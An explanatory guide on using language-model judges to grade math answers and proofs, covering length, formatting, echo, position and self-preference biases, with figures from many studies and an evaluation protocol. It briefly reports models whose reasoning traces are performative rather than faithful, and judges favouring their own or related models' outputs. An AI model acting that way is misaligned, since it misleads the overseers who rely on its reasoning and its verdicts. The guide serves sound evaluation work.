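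Some disagreements come from unclear rules. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* reports that humans had failed about one in seven of the proofs that three inexpensive judges all passed. Most of these were near misses that the humans had scored 4 or 5, grades the judges could not give. When GPT-5.5 reviewed a sample of the disputed proofs, its decision often depended on a specific convention, such as whether a proof may cite a classical theorem without proving it. Evaluators can settle such conventions in advance, as Dekoninck and colleagues did by accepting any theorem with a Wikipedia article.

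### When the answer contradicts the reasoning

Sometimes the reasoning leads to one answer and the response gives another. In an invented example from *TrAC* (2026), the trace divides an equation by 3 to get x − 2 = 8 and correctly finds x = 10, but the response gives 8. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) reports a real case. After a user asked "Are you sure?", Qwen3-32B worked through a multiple-choice question again and chose C in its trace, but answered D.

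The judge should grade correctness by the response's final answer. If the correct answer is 3/10, a response that derives 3/10 but ends with "9/25" is wrong. One that derives 9/25 but ends with "3/10" is right, though its reasoning doesn't support the answer. Neither would pass as a proof. The judge shouldn't correct the first response's final answer, but an evaluator who needs an answer for a user can test the derived 3/10 as a third candidate.

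*Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of mismatch. The answer may reverse the reasoning's conclusion or ignore considerations it raised. The reasoning may also contradict itself, or be too thin to have produced such a specific answer. Thin reasoning is weak evidence of a problem when the question is easy. For the bag problem, the single line "Three of the ten pairs are red" is enough.

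*TrAC* describes a way to detect mismatches automatically. After the model finishes its trace, the program adds a cue for the final answer and has the model answer again. In the invented example, the second answer is 10, which shows that the original answer, 8, was a mistake. This tests whether the trace supports the answer, but not whether either is right. On Response B, the model would probably give 9/25 again.

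Even a trace that agrees with its answer may not show how the model reached that answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examined nine open models and found that they often settled on an answer internally before the trace reached it. A judge should therefore check a trace as it would any other argument, without assuming that it records the model's actual process.

### Which part of the response to show

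An evaluator can show the judge only the final answer, the answer with its written solution, or the whole trace as well.

| What the judge sees | What it is good for | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | Checking against a reference or the judge's own solution | The judge can't see where a mistake occurred |
| Answer and written solution | Finding the disputed step; grading a proof | A convincing wrong argument may sway the judge |
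| Answer, solution and trace | Investigating a mismatch or a suspected lucky guess | The trace may mislead the judge, and abandoned attempts may count against a right answer |

When the task asks for an answer, it makes sense to show the judge the final answers first, and the written solutions only after the judge has solved the problem and marked both answers. B's argument is then less likely to influence the judge before the judge has worked out that the first ball stays out of the bag.

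Tu and colleagues compared short answers with and without the full trace, so their results don't show how a written solution would affect the judge. A solution is usually shorter than a trace and leaves out abandoned attempts, but it can still be persuasive and wrong.

For a proof, the judge should grade the written solution without the trace, because the solution has to stand on its own. A mistake that the model made and discarded while thinking shouldn't lower the grade. A step missing from the solution is still missing even if the model worked it out in the trace.

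Evaluators should also show judges the same parts of both responses. If one company returns full traces and another returns only summaries, a judge who sees everything gets far more material from one model. Hiding both traces removes that difference, but A still has no written solution and B does, so judges still need the instruction to ignore missing working.

A judge who can't solve the problem will have to mark both responses "uncertain" if they look only at the final answers. The written solutions are the best evidence available, but the verdict should stay "undecided" unless the judge can verify the step where the solutions differ.

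## Length, repetition and style

The judge can check Response B's argument, which contains the step where B goes wrong, but the three repetitions of its conclusion add nothing to check. Other features can also make a response look more thorough or professional than it is.

| Feature | Example on the bag problem | Is it evidence about the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Useful length | Explaining why the second ball is red with probability 2/4 | Yes, if the judge checks it |
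| Padding | Making the same argument twice in different words before answering | No |
| Echo | Writing "The answer is 9/25" three more times after giving the answer | Weak, because error-prone models echo more |
| Formatting | Headings, bold type or a box around 9/25 | No, though a box helps a program find the answer |

Judges can usually tell when extra length is useful. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* (2026; not the paper of the same name by Thakur and colleagues) paired 25 complete answers with versions that stopped early. Five judge models chose the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time.

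### What echo does to a verdict

Echo happens when a model fails to stop after its final answer. It may repeat a phrase, or write a new question and answer it. Remeli and Hardt used a model to detect echo and told it not to count long explanations, trial and error, or a rephrased final answer. By this definition, "12 + 30 = 42" followed by "The final answer is 42" is not echo, but three copies of "The answer is 9/25" are.

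Echo appeared in 65% of the answers that 13 models gave to BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. The rate ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 97.8% for the very small Qwen3-0.6B. The prompts for these tasks include worked questions and answers, which probably encourage a model to continue the pattern, so echo may be much rarer in ordinary use.

Answers with echo were more often wrong and lost more comparisons, so the judge could have rejected them for being wrong and ignored the echo. To separate the two explanations, Remeli and Hardt took 500 pairs in which neither response had echo. They made two altered versions of each pair by appending the question and answer three times to one response or the other. OpenAI's o3 then judged all three versions. It had to pick the response it was more confident was correct and could not call a tie.

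| Version of the pair | How often o3 chose A |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 65% |
| Echo added to A | 29% |
| Echo added to B | 81% |

Although the answers were the same in every version, moving the echo from B to A lowered A's chance of winning by 52 percentage points (95% confidence interval 46 to 57).

On 108 pairs with exactly one right response, the same change lowered A's chance by only 7 points. The confidence interval ran from a 21-point drop to a 6-point rise, so the sample is too small to distinguish no effect from a moderate one. The 52-point figure covers all 500 pairs. If those include the 108, the drop on the other 392, where both responses were right or both were wrong, was about 64 points.

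It seems that o3 judged by correctness where it could and used repetition as a tiebreaker. This does little harm if both responses are right, but it is more serious if they give different wrong answers. Suppose Response B's 9/25 is compared with 1/10, and both are wrong. A judge that must choose may pick 1/10 because Response B repeats itself, and someone reading the verdict would conclude that 1/10 is correct.

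By a rough calculation, echo could change about 8 verdicts in every 100 disagreements between the two models in the earlier example. Neither answer was right in 21 of those disagreements, and the calculation assumes that one response in each of those 21 pairs had echo, which cut its chance of winning by 36 points (from 65% to 29%). On very hard problems, where both answers might be wrong in 60 of 100 disagreements, the same assumptions give about 22 changed verdicts. These figures are only illustrations, because Remeli and Hardt did not report a separate result for pairs with two different wrong answers.

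Echo distorts rankings of models less than it distorts single verdicts. Weaker models echo more, so penalising echo tends to push the ranking in the right direction. Remeli and Hardt built rankings from only the pairs in which both responses were right or both were wrong. These still resembled the accuracy rankings, with an average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.68, compared with 0.80 when they used all pairs. But a clue that helps rank models may not help distinguish one model's right answers from its wrong ones. Qwen3-0.6B echoed almost every time, so echo in one of its answers is almost no evidence of whether that answer is wrong.

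### Longer answers and formatted answers

Some early model judges favored answers padded with repetition. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained numbered lists, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and inserted the new list before the original, so an answer with five points appeared to have ten. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time.

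The two kinds of repetition look different, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with o3's tendency to judge echo unfavorably. A rephrased list can pass for extra detail, while the same question and answer repeated three times looks like a malfunction. The studies also used different judges, so they don't show how o3 would evaluate the padded lists.

Judges from 2024 and 2025 no longer share a single preference about length. Soumik gave five of them 50 pairs in which one response was about 2.8 times as long as the other but had the same content. The judges also compared responses in markdown, a simple system for adding headings, bullet points and bold type, with the same content in plain prose. They could call a tie, which was the expected verdict on every pair. The bias score is

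b = (share of verdicts for the longer or formatted response) − (share for the other response).

For example, a judge that chose the longer response in 60% of pairs, chose the shorter in 16% and called a tie in the rest would score +0.44.

| Judge | Preference for longer text | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
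| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards shorter responses, but by a margin of only six pairs in 50 (−0.12). The preference for markdown is much stronger and appears in models from three companies. That preference could be reasonable if markdown made the responses easier to read, so Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every model judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

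Formatting also mattered far more than order, since no judge's preference for the first or second position exceeded 0.04. However, Soumik measured the effect of order with identical responses, which are easy to call a tie. Zheng and colleagues' judges always called a tie on identical answers, even though they had strong position bias on similar ones.

These preferences all concern responses with equal content. They show what a judge relies on when neither answer is better, which is also when echo mattered most.

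### Wrong answers that look better

A harder test is whether style can make a judge choose a wrong answer over a right one. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave three judges 500 pairs of right and wrong answers for each of several styles. One set, from an earlier study, tested whether judges favour wordier wrong answers to school mathematics problems. For the other sets, Llama 3.3 70B made the wrong answers more impressive and the right ones plainer, with instructions not to change what the answers claimed.

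In one pair, George has 200 bananas and 45% more pears than bananas, and the question is how many fruits he has. The right response calculates 290 pears and 490 fruits in plain text. The wrong one counts only the extra 90 pears and gets 290 fruits, but it has a heading for every step, typeset equations and a box around the answer.

The table shows how often each judge chose the right answer with a standard prompt, with an added warning about the particular bias, and after critiquing its own first verdict for that bias.

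| Judge | Style of the wrong answer | Standard prompt | Warning | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Wordier | 94.0% | 95.2% | 98.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Formatted | 97.6% | 96.8% | 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Fake citations | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Wordier | 95.0% | 94.4% | 95.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Formatted | 95.2% | 94.6% | 97.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Fake citations | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
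| Gemma 4 26B | Wordier | 76.4% | 75.4% | 91.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Formatted | 91.2% | 90.8% | 95.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Fake citations | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

Formatting rarely misled these judges. Some of the remaining errors may have occurred because the judges got the problem wrong, regardless of style. The paper doesn't report accuracy on the same pairs without the restyling, so it's unclear how many errors the restyling caused.

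Fake citations were much more effective at misleading the judges. One wrong answer attributes the claim that phones die if charged past 100% to a 2021 paper by "Sokolov et al." Gemma did no better than guessing on such pairs. The citations seem to explain most of the difference, though the questions may also be hard, since they come from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Yin and colleagues used the same question set to test wrong answers written in a very confident tone, and Gemma scored 92.8% on those while Claude scored 99.0%. Unlike a confident tone, a citation looks like evidence, and these judges couldn't look it up.

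Judges also find formal proofs hard to check. The proofs in *FormalRewardBench* are in Lean, a language whose proofs a program can verify step by step, but the judges must decide without running that program. As on JudgeBench, a verdict counts only if it is right with the two proofs shown in both orders, so guessing scores 25%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 60% when the wrong proof was long and elaborate, and 52% when it had comments presenting its errors as correct. It scored lower still, 46%, when the wrong proof differed from the right one by a single small change, so it evidently had more trouble finding the error than resisting the length.

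Some smaller models trained as judges had more trouble with length. CompassJudger-14B scored 28% on the small changes and 2% on the long wrong proofs. RISE-Judge-7B fell from 16% to 0%. Scores that far below 25% suggest that the models consistently chose either the elaborate proof or the proof in a certain position.

Taken with the echo experiment, these results suggest that style has the most influence when the judge can't verify the content. Headings should have little effect on a judge that can solve George's fruit problem, but style may sway the same judge much more on a research problem it can't solve.

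### Do judges use the final answer?

Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Calculation to Adjudication*, found signs that judges recognise and favour the work of a stronger model. They used pairs of responses from eight open models to mathematics problems. When Qwen 2 72B was right and the much weaker Mistral 7B was wrong on MATH, Qwen, acting as judge, chose the right answer 99.1% of the time. When Mistral was right and Qwen was wrong, it chose the right answer only 6.1% of the time. Llama 3 70B and Yi 1.5 34B judged those pairs almost as badly, so Qwen's preference for its own work can't fully explain the result.

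Stephan and colleagues suspect that the larger model's writing style misled the judges. But Mistral was right and Qwen wrong on only 1.4% of the problems, and these were probably unusual. The judges may have made the same mistakes as Qwen, or Mistral may have reached the right answer by luck after poor reasoning.

To see what the judges were relying on, the researchers first swapped the two responses' final answers and left the reasoning unchanged. A judge that decided by the final answer would reverse its verdict, but the judges kept their original verdict in 71% to 79% of cases.

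One problem asks how many Post-it notes Candice bought if she started with 80, used 220 and had 23 left. The correct answer is 163. After the answers were swapped, the response with sound reasoning contained the line "243 − 80 = 197" and gave 197 as its answer. Qwen 2 72B still chose it and called its calculation accurate, although the other response now ended with 163.

This shows that the judge overlooked a false subtraction and a wrong final answer, but not that it relied on style. The chosen response also had the better reasoning, so a judge that follows the reasoning and a judge that follows the style would both keep their verdicts. If the task asks for an answer, the response that gives 163 should win.

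In the second test, Stephan and colleagues replaced every number in the responses with an X and told the judges to consider only the reasoning. The judges kept their verdicts in 45% to 63% of cases. This is weak evidence of a style preference, since a judge choosing at random between two responses would keep about half of its verdicts. Some judges also detected the tampering or refused to choose. Masking didn't hide everything, either. In a problem about a frog climbing out of a well, Llama 3 70B restored the missing distances from the question, and the response it chose still showed the correct option letter, D.

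Swapping the final answers is still a useful way for evaluators to test their own judge. If the judge prefers the same response after the swap, its verdicts aren't reliable evidence about which answer is right. A judge that first grades the final answers on their own, as the previous section recommends, is less likely to fail this test.

### Cleaning up the responses

An evaluator can remove echo before the judge sees the responses, but simply deleting everything after the first answer is risky. If a response gives 9/25 and then corrects itself to 3/10, the cut would turn a right response into a wrong one. A safer method has four steps:

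1. Keep a copy of the original response and record its final answer.
2. Delete exact repetitions after that answer, and any new question that the model has written for itself along with its answer.
3. Keep any later text that corrects, qualifies or explains the answer.
4. Extract the final answer again and check that it hasn't changed.

The first step, extracting the answer, also needs care, because a program can record the wrong answer when a response continues into a new question. Suppose Response A correctly answers 3/10, then poses a new question about a bag of four red balls and one blue and correctly answers 3/5. A program that takes the last fraction will record 3/5 and mark A wrong.

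Remeli and Hardt tested what happens when echo is added, but not when an evaluator removes it. Removing it should make verdicts less arbitrary when both answers are wrong, but it can't make the verdicts correct. A judge choosing between two wrong answers, such as 9/25 and 1/10, will use some other difference, such as length or formatting, unless it is allowed to answer "neither".

A program can easily delete headings, bold type and bullet points from both responses. It should leave mathematics and code alone, because losing a superscript turns 2¹⁰ into 210, and indentation affects what a Python program does. Comments in a Lean proof can be deleted, since they don't affect whether the proof is valid, but an evaluator who has Lean should use it to check the proof instead. It is better not to have a language model rewrite the responses in a neutral style, because it may correct or introduce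 errors.

Telling the judge to ignore style takes less work than editing the responses, but in Yin and colleagues' tests, only the warning about citations helped much. It raised accuracy by about 12 points for Claude and gpt-oss-120b and 24 points for Gemma, perhaps because it specified that fake or unverifiable references don't make an answer more correct. A warning about length changed accuracy by about one point in either direction, and a warning about formatting slightly lowered it for all three judges. These two warnings may have added little because the standard prompt already included instructions to focus on factual correctness and avoid bias.

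Asking the judge to critique its own verdict worked better against length and formatting biases. The judge gives a verdict, checks whether a named bias influenced it, and then decides again. Gemma's accuracy rose by 15 points on pairs where the wrong answer was wordier. Part of any such gain could come from a second look at the problem, but naming the bias seems to matter. Claude's accuracy on these pairs rose from 94.0% to only 94.8% when it checked for "any systematic bias", but to 98.6% when it checked specifically for a preference for length.

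Self-critique was less effective than a warning against fake citations. Claude initially chose the wrong answer in 106 of those pairs, of which self-critique corrected 28 and the warning corrected 62. In its critiques, Claude typically recognised that the citation was fake and the claim false, but still found no bias because the wrong answer addressed the question. Feedback from a small model trained specifically to detect bias made all three judges less accurate on formatted answers. The model's training data did not include formatting bias.

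Removing echo and decorative formatting adds almost no overhead, so it suits large batches. Self-critique adds two calls per verdict, so it makes more sense for pairs where the judge can't verify either answer independently. For rankings, evaluators can also correct for length statistically after judging.

### When repetition should count against a response

Repetition can be a fault even though it doesn't make an answer wrong. It wastes the reader's time and costs customers money if they pay by the token. A response that repeats itself until it reaches the length limit may never finish the task. If the user asked for a single fraction, repeating the answer three more times violates the instruction.

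An evaluator can mark repetition separately from correctness. If Response A gave the correct answer, 3/10, and then repeated it twenty times, while Response B gave a wrong answer with less repetition, A would still win on correctness. An evaluator choosing a response for a user could delete the repeated lines. When both answers are right, it is reasonable to prefer the response without repetition, as long as the record shows that this was the reason.

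The distinction matters most in training. If every attempt in a group is wrong and the judge prefers those without echo, the model learns to stop on time, but the reward also reinforces the wrong answers in those attempts. A separate penalty for echo would teach the model to stop without rewarding an answer of 1/10 over one of 9/25.

Repetition affects correctness only when the repeated text changes the answer. A response that gives 3/10 twice and then ends with 9/25 has either changed its answer or contradicted itself, and the judge should treat it like any other response with two answers.

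## Order of presentation, authorship and chance

A verdict can also depend on which response the judge reads first, which model wrote each response, and chance, even though none of these affects which answer is right. Evaluators usually check for order effects with the two-order test. They give the judge each pair twice, swapping the responses the second time, and accept a verdict only if the same response wins both times.

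### What the two-order test catches

A simple model shows how much the test helps. Suppose each pair contains one right and one wrong response, and the judge knows which is right in a share *d* of pairs. In the other pairs it guesses, choosing the first response with probability *f*, independently each time.

A judge that guesses is right twice only if it picks the first response when the correct one is shown first, and the second response after the swap. If it picks the first response with probability *f* when guessing, the probability of being right twice is *f*(1 − *f*), or 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 when *f* is 0.7. The probability of being wrong twice is the same.

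| Result of the two judgements | Formula | Biased judge (*d* = 0.5, *f* = 0.7) | Coin-flipper (*d* = 0, *f* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right both times | *d* + (1 − *d*)*f*(1 − *f*) | 60.5% | 25% |
| Wrong both times | (1 − *d*)*f*(1 − *f*) | 10.5% | 25% |
| Contradictory | (1 − *d*)(*f*² + (1 − *f*)²) | 29% | 50% |

The biased judge gives consistent verdicts on 71% of pairs, and 60.5/71 = 85% of those verdicts are right. A single judgement in a random order would be right 75% of the time. The verdicts that pass the test are therefore 10 points more reliable, but the test requires twice as many calls and leaves 29% of pairs without a verdict.

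The test works better on a judge with a stronger position bias, because its guesses agree by chance less often. If *f* rises to 0.9, 92% of consistent verdicts are right. A judge with *f* = 0.5 has no position bias, but half of its guesses agree by chance, and the figure drops to 83%.

Judging each pair once, in a random order, takes fewer judgments than judging it in both orders and still protects comparisons between models from order bias. If two models are equally good and the evaluator always puts the first model's response first, the biased judge would give that model 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 60% of the wins. A random order brings the expected share back to 50%, but it doesn't show which individual verdicts were guesses.

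### Why guessing scores 25% on JudgeBench

Under the two-order scoring that Tan and colleagues use, random guessing scores 25%, as the table shows. They describe GPT-4o's 50.9% with the plain prompt as no better than random guessing, which would be true if each pair were judged in a single order. If GPT-4o's guesses had no position bias, a score of 50.9% means that it identified the better answer without guessing in about 34% of the pairs and would have been right about 67% of the time in a single order, making it a weak judge but clearly better than chance.

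Against the same 25% baseline, JudgeLM-7B, a model trained for judging, scored at the level of guessing (25.1%), as did Gemini 1.5 Pro on the coding pairs (26.2%). PandaLM, another trained judge, scored 13.1%. A judge can score that low without preferring wrong answers, since one that knew nothing and chose the same position 84% of the time would get about the same score. Tan and colleagues also counted one right verdict plus one tie as correct, so a judge choosing at random among A, B and a tie would score 33% rather than 25%.

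Reward models need another baseline. They score each response separately, so swapping the responses can't change the result, and guessing gives 50%. The best reward model in the study and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored 64.3%, and Tan and colleagues call the two comparable in accuracy. On the simple model, though, that score implies that the reward model judged 29% of the pairs correctly without guessing, compared with 52% for Claude. On the coding pairs, four of the five reward models scored exactly 50%.

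### Position bias in recent judges

The size and direction of position bias vary between judges. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the first response's share of wins differed from 50% for 21 judges on MT-Bench. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. Reasoning models and the strongest general models were less biased than small, cheap ones.

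Some judges favour the response shown second. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined comparisons of news summaries where swapping the order changed the verdict. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second summary both times in 794 of 908 such cases, and the first summary both times in only one. GPT-4o-mini also leaned towards the second summary, in 273 of 329 cases. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, however, GPT-4o-mini seemed to favour the first response, which won on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4o-mini had written one of the two responses to each question, and the paper acknowledges that a preference for its own work may explain part of the result. A bias measured on one task may not carry over to another.

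A newer model can still judge long responses badly. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that when the two responses were swapped, GPT-5.2 chose the same position both times on 55.6% of pairs in one dataset, and GPT-4o-mini did so on 78.7% in another. Flipping a coin would give this result on only 50% of pairs, so these judges must have favoured one position. Even if GPT-5.2 had guessed on every pair, it would have had to pick its favoured position 67% of the time to reach 55.6%.

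Those pairs tested preferences about long texts. Current judges are more consistent on problems with right answers. Subramanian's JudgeBench results imply that Claude Opus 5.5 contradicted itself on at most 10.6% of pairs, and GPT-5.6 with reasoning on at most 13.8%.

The largest swap test here shows how much the effect of order depends on the pair being compared. In *FrontierFinance*, Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026) had three models judge which of two finance questions would take an analyst more work and rate their confidence from 1 to 3. The researchers then repeated 20,000 comparisons with the questions in reverse order. The table shows how often the verdict changed.

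| Confidence | The three combined | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close call | 28% | 27% | 33% | 44% |
| Clear | 11% | 12% | 17% | 28% |
| Very clear | 2% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| All comparisons | 7% | 11% | 14% | 21% |

The changes hardly affected the ranking of questions by difficulty. Zhang and colleagues gave close calls less than a third of the weight of clear ones, and when they recalculated the ranking from the swapped verdicts, it had a correlation of 0.996 with the original. The judges were comparing difficulty, so the exact rates may not apply to judging correctness. Still, it makes sense to ask a judge how close the call was and to collect extra judgements where it reports doubt.

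*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that inconsistency depends so much on how close the pairs are that it is a poor measure of a judge's quality. An evaluator choosing between two judges should at least compare them on the same pairs. Even when one answer is right and the other is wrong, a pair can be close in the sense that the judge has trouble telling which is right. For example, a judge that can't solve the bag problem may find it hard to choose between 3/10 and 9/25.

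### Consistent and wrong

The simple model leaves out an important kind of error, in which a judge solves the problem incorrectly, rather than guessing, and reaches the same wrong verdict in both orders. For example, a judge that assumes the first ball is put back, as Response B does, will choose B in either position.

In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges compared JudgeBench pairs in both orders. When a judge's choice changed after the swap, its first verdict was right 47–51% of the time, about what guessing would produce, but even choices that stayed the same were right only 60–69% of the time.

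Adding confident mistakes to the model gives a similar figure. Suppose the judge knows the right answer in 50% of pairs, is confidently wrong in 20%, and guesses in the remaining 30%, again with *f* = 0.7. It is then right both times in 50% + 0.3 × 21% = 56.3% of pairs and wrong both times in 26.3%. This judge is less accurate than the one that made no confident mistakes, with 68% of its consistent verdicts right instead of 85%. But it looks more reliable on a swap test, because it contradicts itself in 17% of pairs instead of 29%.

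*Will the Judge Flip?* also trained a simple classifier to predict whether a judge's choice would change if the responses were swapped, using the judge's internal activity from one order only. The classifier did better than predictions made without that activity. Evaluators who run the judge themselves could use it to avoid some second calls, but a predicted "no change", like an observed one, is little evidence that the verdict is right.

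### Variation between runs

Even with the order fixed, a model judge can change its verdict, because models usually generate text with some randomness. *The Coin Flip Judge?* asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini to judge 29 tasks 50 times each. It defined the flip rate as the share of verdicts that differed from the most common one:

flip rate = 1 − (number of most common verdicts)/(number of trials).

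The mean flip rate was 13.6%, but most questions had much lower rates. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, while each judge had eight questions with rates above 20%. One question reached 56%. Rates above 50% were possible because the judges could also declare a tie.

Because of this unevenness, three or four repeats are plenty for most pairs but far too few for the difficult ones. If every question had a flip rate of 13.6% and no ties, the majority of three verdicts would match the judge's usual choice 95% of the time. In the study, it took 11 verdicts to match the majority of all 50 verdicts 95% of the time. For the 15 least stable questions, 15 verdicts matched it only 90% of the time, and the paper puts the number needed for 95% at more than 50.

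These figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary use. The study was small, both judges are now old, and the researcher chose responses of similar quality, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The order of the responses also varied between trials, so some of the flips reflect position bias rather than chance. The paper counts verdicts that depart from the majority as incorrect, but the majority of 50 verdicts is only the judge's most common opinion, which may be wrong.

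Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model always choose its most likely next word, reduced the mean flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) estimated the remaining variation more cleanly by fixing the judge's version, the temperature and the order, then running the same comparisons ten times. One judge's flip rate was about 2.9% in either order. The same model won overall in every run, but its opponent was clearly weaker, so results might be less stable when the models are closer in quality.

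The wording of the instructions can matter more than order, authorship or chance. *The Coin Flip Judge?* tried a second prompt with the same meaning on ten of its questions, and the most common verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases, which repeating one prompt many times would not reveal.

Repeating a judgement in only one order can make a moderate bias look like a solid result. If the judge is guessing on a pair and *f* = 0.7, a majority of 11 verdicts in the same order will favour the first response 92% of the time. If the evaluator uses each order equally often, the bias cancels and the votes tend to split evenly, which correctly suggests that the judge is guessing.

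### A judge's own style and its own errors

A model judge may choose its own response because it favours the style, such as the wording, layout or amount of detail, or because it repeats its original error. If the model that wrote Response B also serves as judge, it may again assume that the ball is put back, get 9/25 and approve B. It would then approve 9/25 from any author, so hiding B's author or rewriting B's prose wouldn't help.

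A preference for its own style can't explain Claude 3.5 Sonnet's poor results on pairs it had written itself, because it wrote both responses in each pair. In other cases, an evaluator can have a different model write up the same wrong answer to test whether the judge accepts it because of the style or because the judge makes the same error. The judge probably shares the error if it accepts both versions equally often, while style is the more likely cause if it mainly accepts its own.

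*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured self-preference in 20 models while holding response quality roughly constant. Each model answered 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every response from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated two responses as equal in quality if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.

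Each model then compared its own responses with equally good ones from other models, in both orders. The researchers recorded how often it chose its own response both times. As a baseline, they gave it equally good pairs written by two other models, and recorded how often it chose a response they had picked in advance. The difference is the self-preference score:

β = (share of pairs in which the judge chose its own response twice) − (share in which it chose the preselected outside response twice).

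| Judge | Own response, both orders | Outside response, both orders | Self-preference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | about 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight models favoured their own responses, nine favoured other models' responses, and three showed no clear bias. Llama 3.2 3B looks perfectly fair only because it almost never chose the same response when the order was swapped, so it was apparently choosing by position. Better judges weren't reliably more neutral. Of the thirteen models that could pick the better of two clearly unequal responses at least 80% of the time, six favoured their own responses by more than 8 points and four favoured others' by more than 8.

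The study is good evidence that self-preference differs between models and that a model can favor other models' responses over its own. It is much weaker evidence about how models judge right and wrong answers, because few of its requests had a correct answer. Its labels of "equal quality" also depend on two model scorers whose scores had a correlation of only 0.66, although the labels matched human experts' groupings on 80% of deliberately difficult pairs. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) instead compared judges' verdicts with those of other models serving as a standard, and found that both the style of the responses and the data used in a judge's later training affected self-preference.

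Yang and colleagues reduced self-preference by having judges choose a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and taking the majority. It fell by an average of 31.5% across four strongly biased models, with most of the improvement coming from LongCat. This method doesn't suit problems with a right answer, because accuracy counts for only one of the five votes.

### Related models and hidden names

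Removing the models' names doesn't remove self-preference. In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) had nine models carry out 178 real scientific requests, and three judges scored the results without knowing which model had produced them. Two of the judges were also among the nine models tested. For each of these two, the researchers calculated the difference between its score for itself and its average score for the other models, then subtracted the same difference as measured by the other two judges. This corrects for a judge's general strictness and for any real superiority that the other judges recognised.

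On the ten-point scale, Grok 4.5 favoured itself by only 0.11 points, but GPT-5.6 Sol favoured itself by 0.83 and the related GPT-5.6 Luna by 1.10. These margins were enough to change the winner. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked itself first and gave Claude Opus 5 an average of 6.40, while the other judges ranked Claude first, with averages of 8.15 and 8.29. Brueckner and colleagues can't say whether GPT-5.6 Sol favoured a familiar style or judged quality differently, and the requests had no reference answers that could settle the question.

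*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence against favouritism. Three attorneys and three model judges marked 341 specific requirements as met or unmet in responses to legal questions. Each judge agreed least with the attorneys when marking models from its own company. The researchers take this as a sign that judges aren't lenient towards those models, but a judge that wrongly passed their work would also disagree with the attorneys more. Still, most of the judges' errors overall were too strict, so widespread favouritism seems unlikely. Specific requirements probably also leave less room for taste than K-Bench's broad scores.

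Judges may not all favour responses from their own model family, but it is reasonable to use a judge from an unrelated family where possible. This removes the most direct form of the bias, though the judge may still make the same mistake as the model that wrote the response.

### A protocol for order, authorship and chance

An evaluator can combine these precautions as follows:

1. Remove model names and other identifying text from both responses, without changing the argument or the answer.
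2. Use a judge from a family that produced neither response.
3. Judge the pair in both orders, in separate conversations, and ask whether the call was close. If the budget allows only one judgement, choose the order at random.
4. Accept the verdict if both judgements agree and neither was close.
5. Otherwise, collect eight more judgements, four in each order, and require at least eight of the ten to agree.
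6. If they don't, record "undecided".

The threshold in step 5 is deliberately high. After two contradictory verdicts, a judge that guessed without position bias would still reach eight matching verdicts out of ten about 7% of the time. If the threshold were a bare majority of six, it would meet it on most pairs.

Repeating judgements only for difficult pairs saves money. If 150 of 1,000 pairs need repeats, the evaluator makes 2,000 + 150 × 8 = 3,200 calls, instead of 10,000 for ten judgements on every pair. The savings are better spent on checking a sample of the stable verdicts against the problem itself, since a judge that wrongly assumes the ball is put back will choose B all ten times.

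## What to do when judges disagree

Two judges can each be consistent and still disagree with each other. On the bag problem, one might always choose 3/10 and the other 9/25. A judge that contradicts itself has a different problem, which showing it the two responses in both orders will reveal. Counting votes doesn't explain why consistent judges disagree, and the way to settle their disagreement depends on the cause.

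| Cause | How it shows itself | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous problem | Each judge's solution is sound under its own reading | The problem's author, or a rule that accepts both answers |
| Different standards of proof | The judges see the same gap in an argument but disagree about whether it matters | A written rule |
| A slip by one judge | The judges' workings differ at a step that either could check | Checking that step |
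| A question beyond them all | No judge can verify the disputed step | A tool, an expert or a verdict of "undecided" |

### Finding the cause

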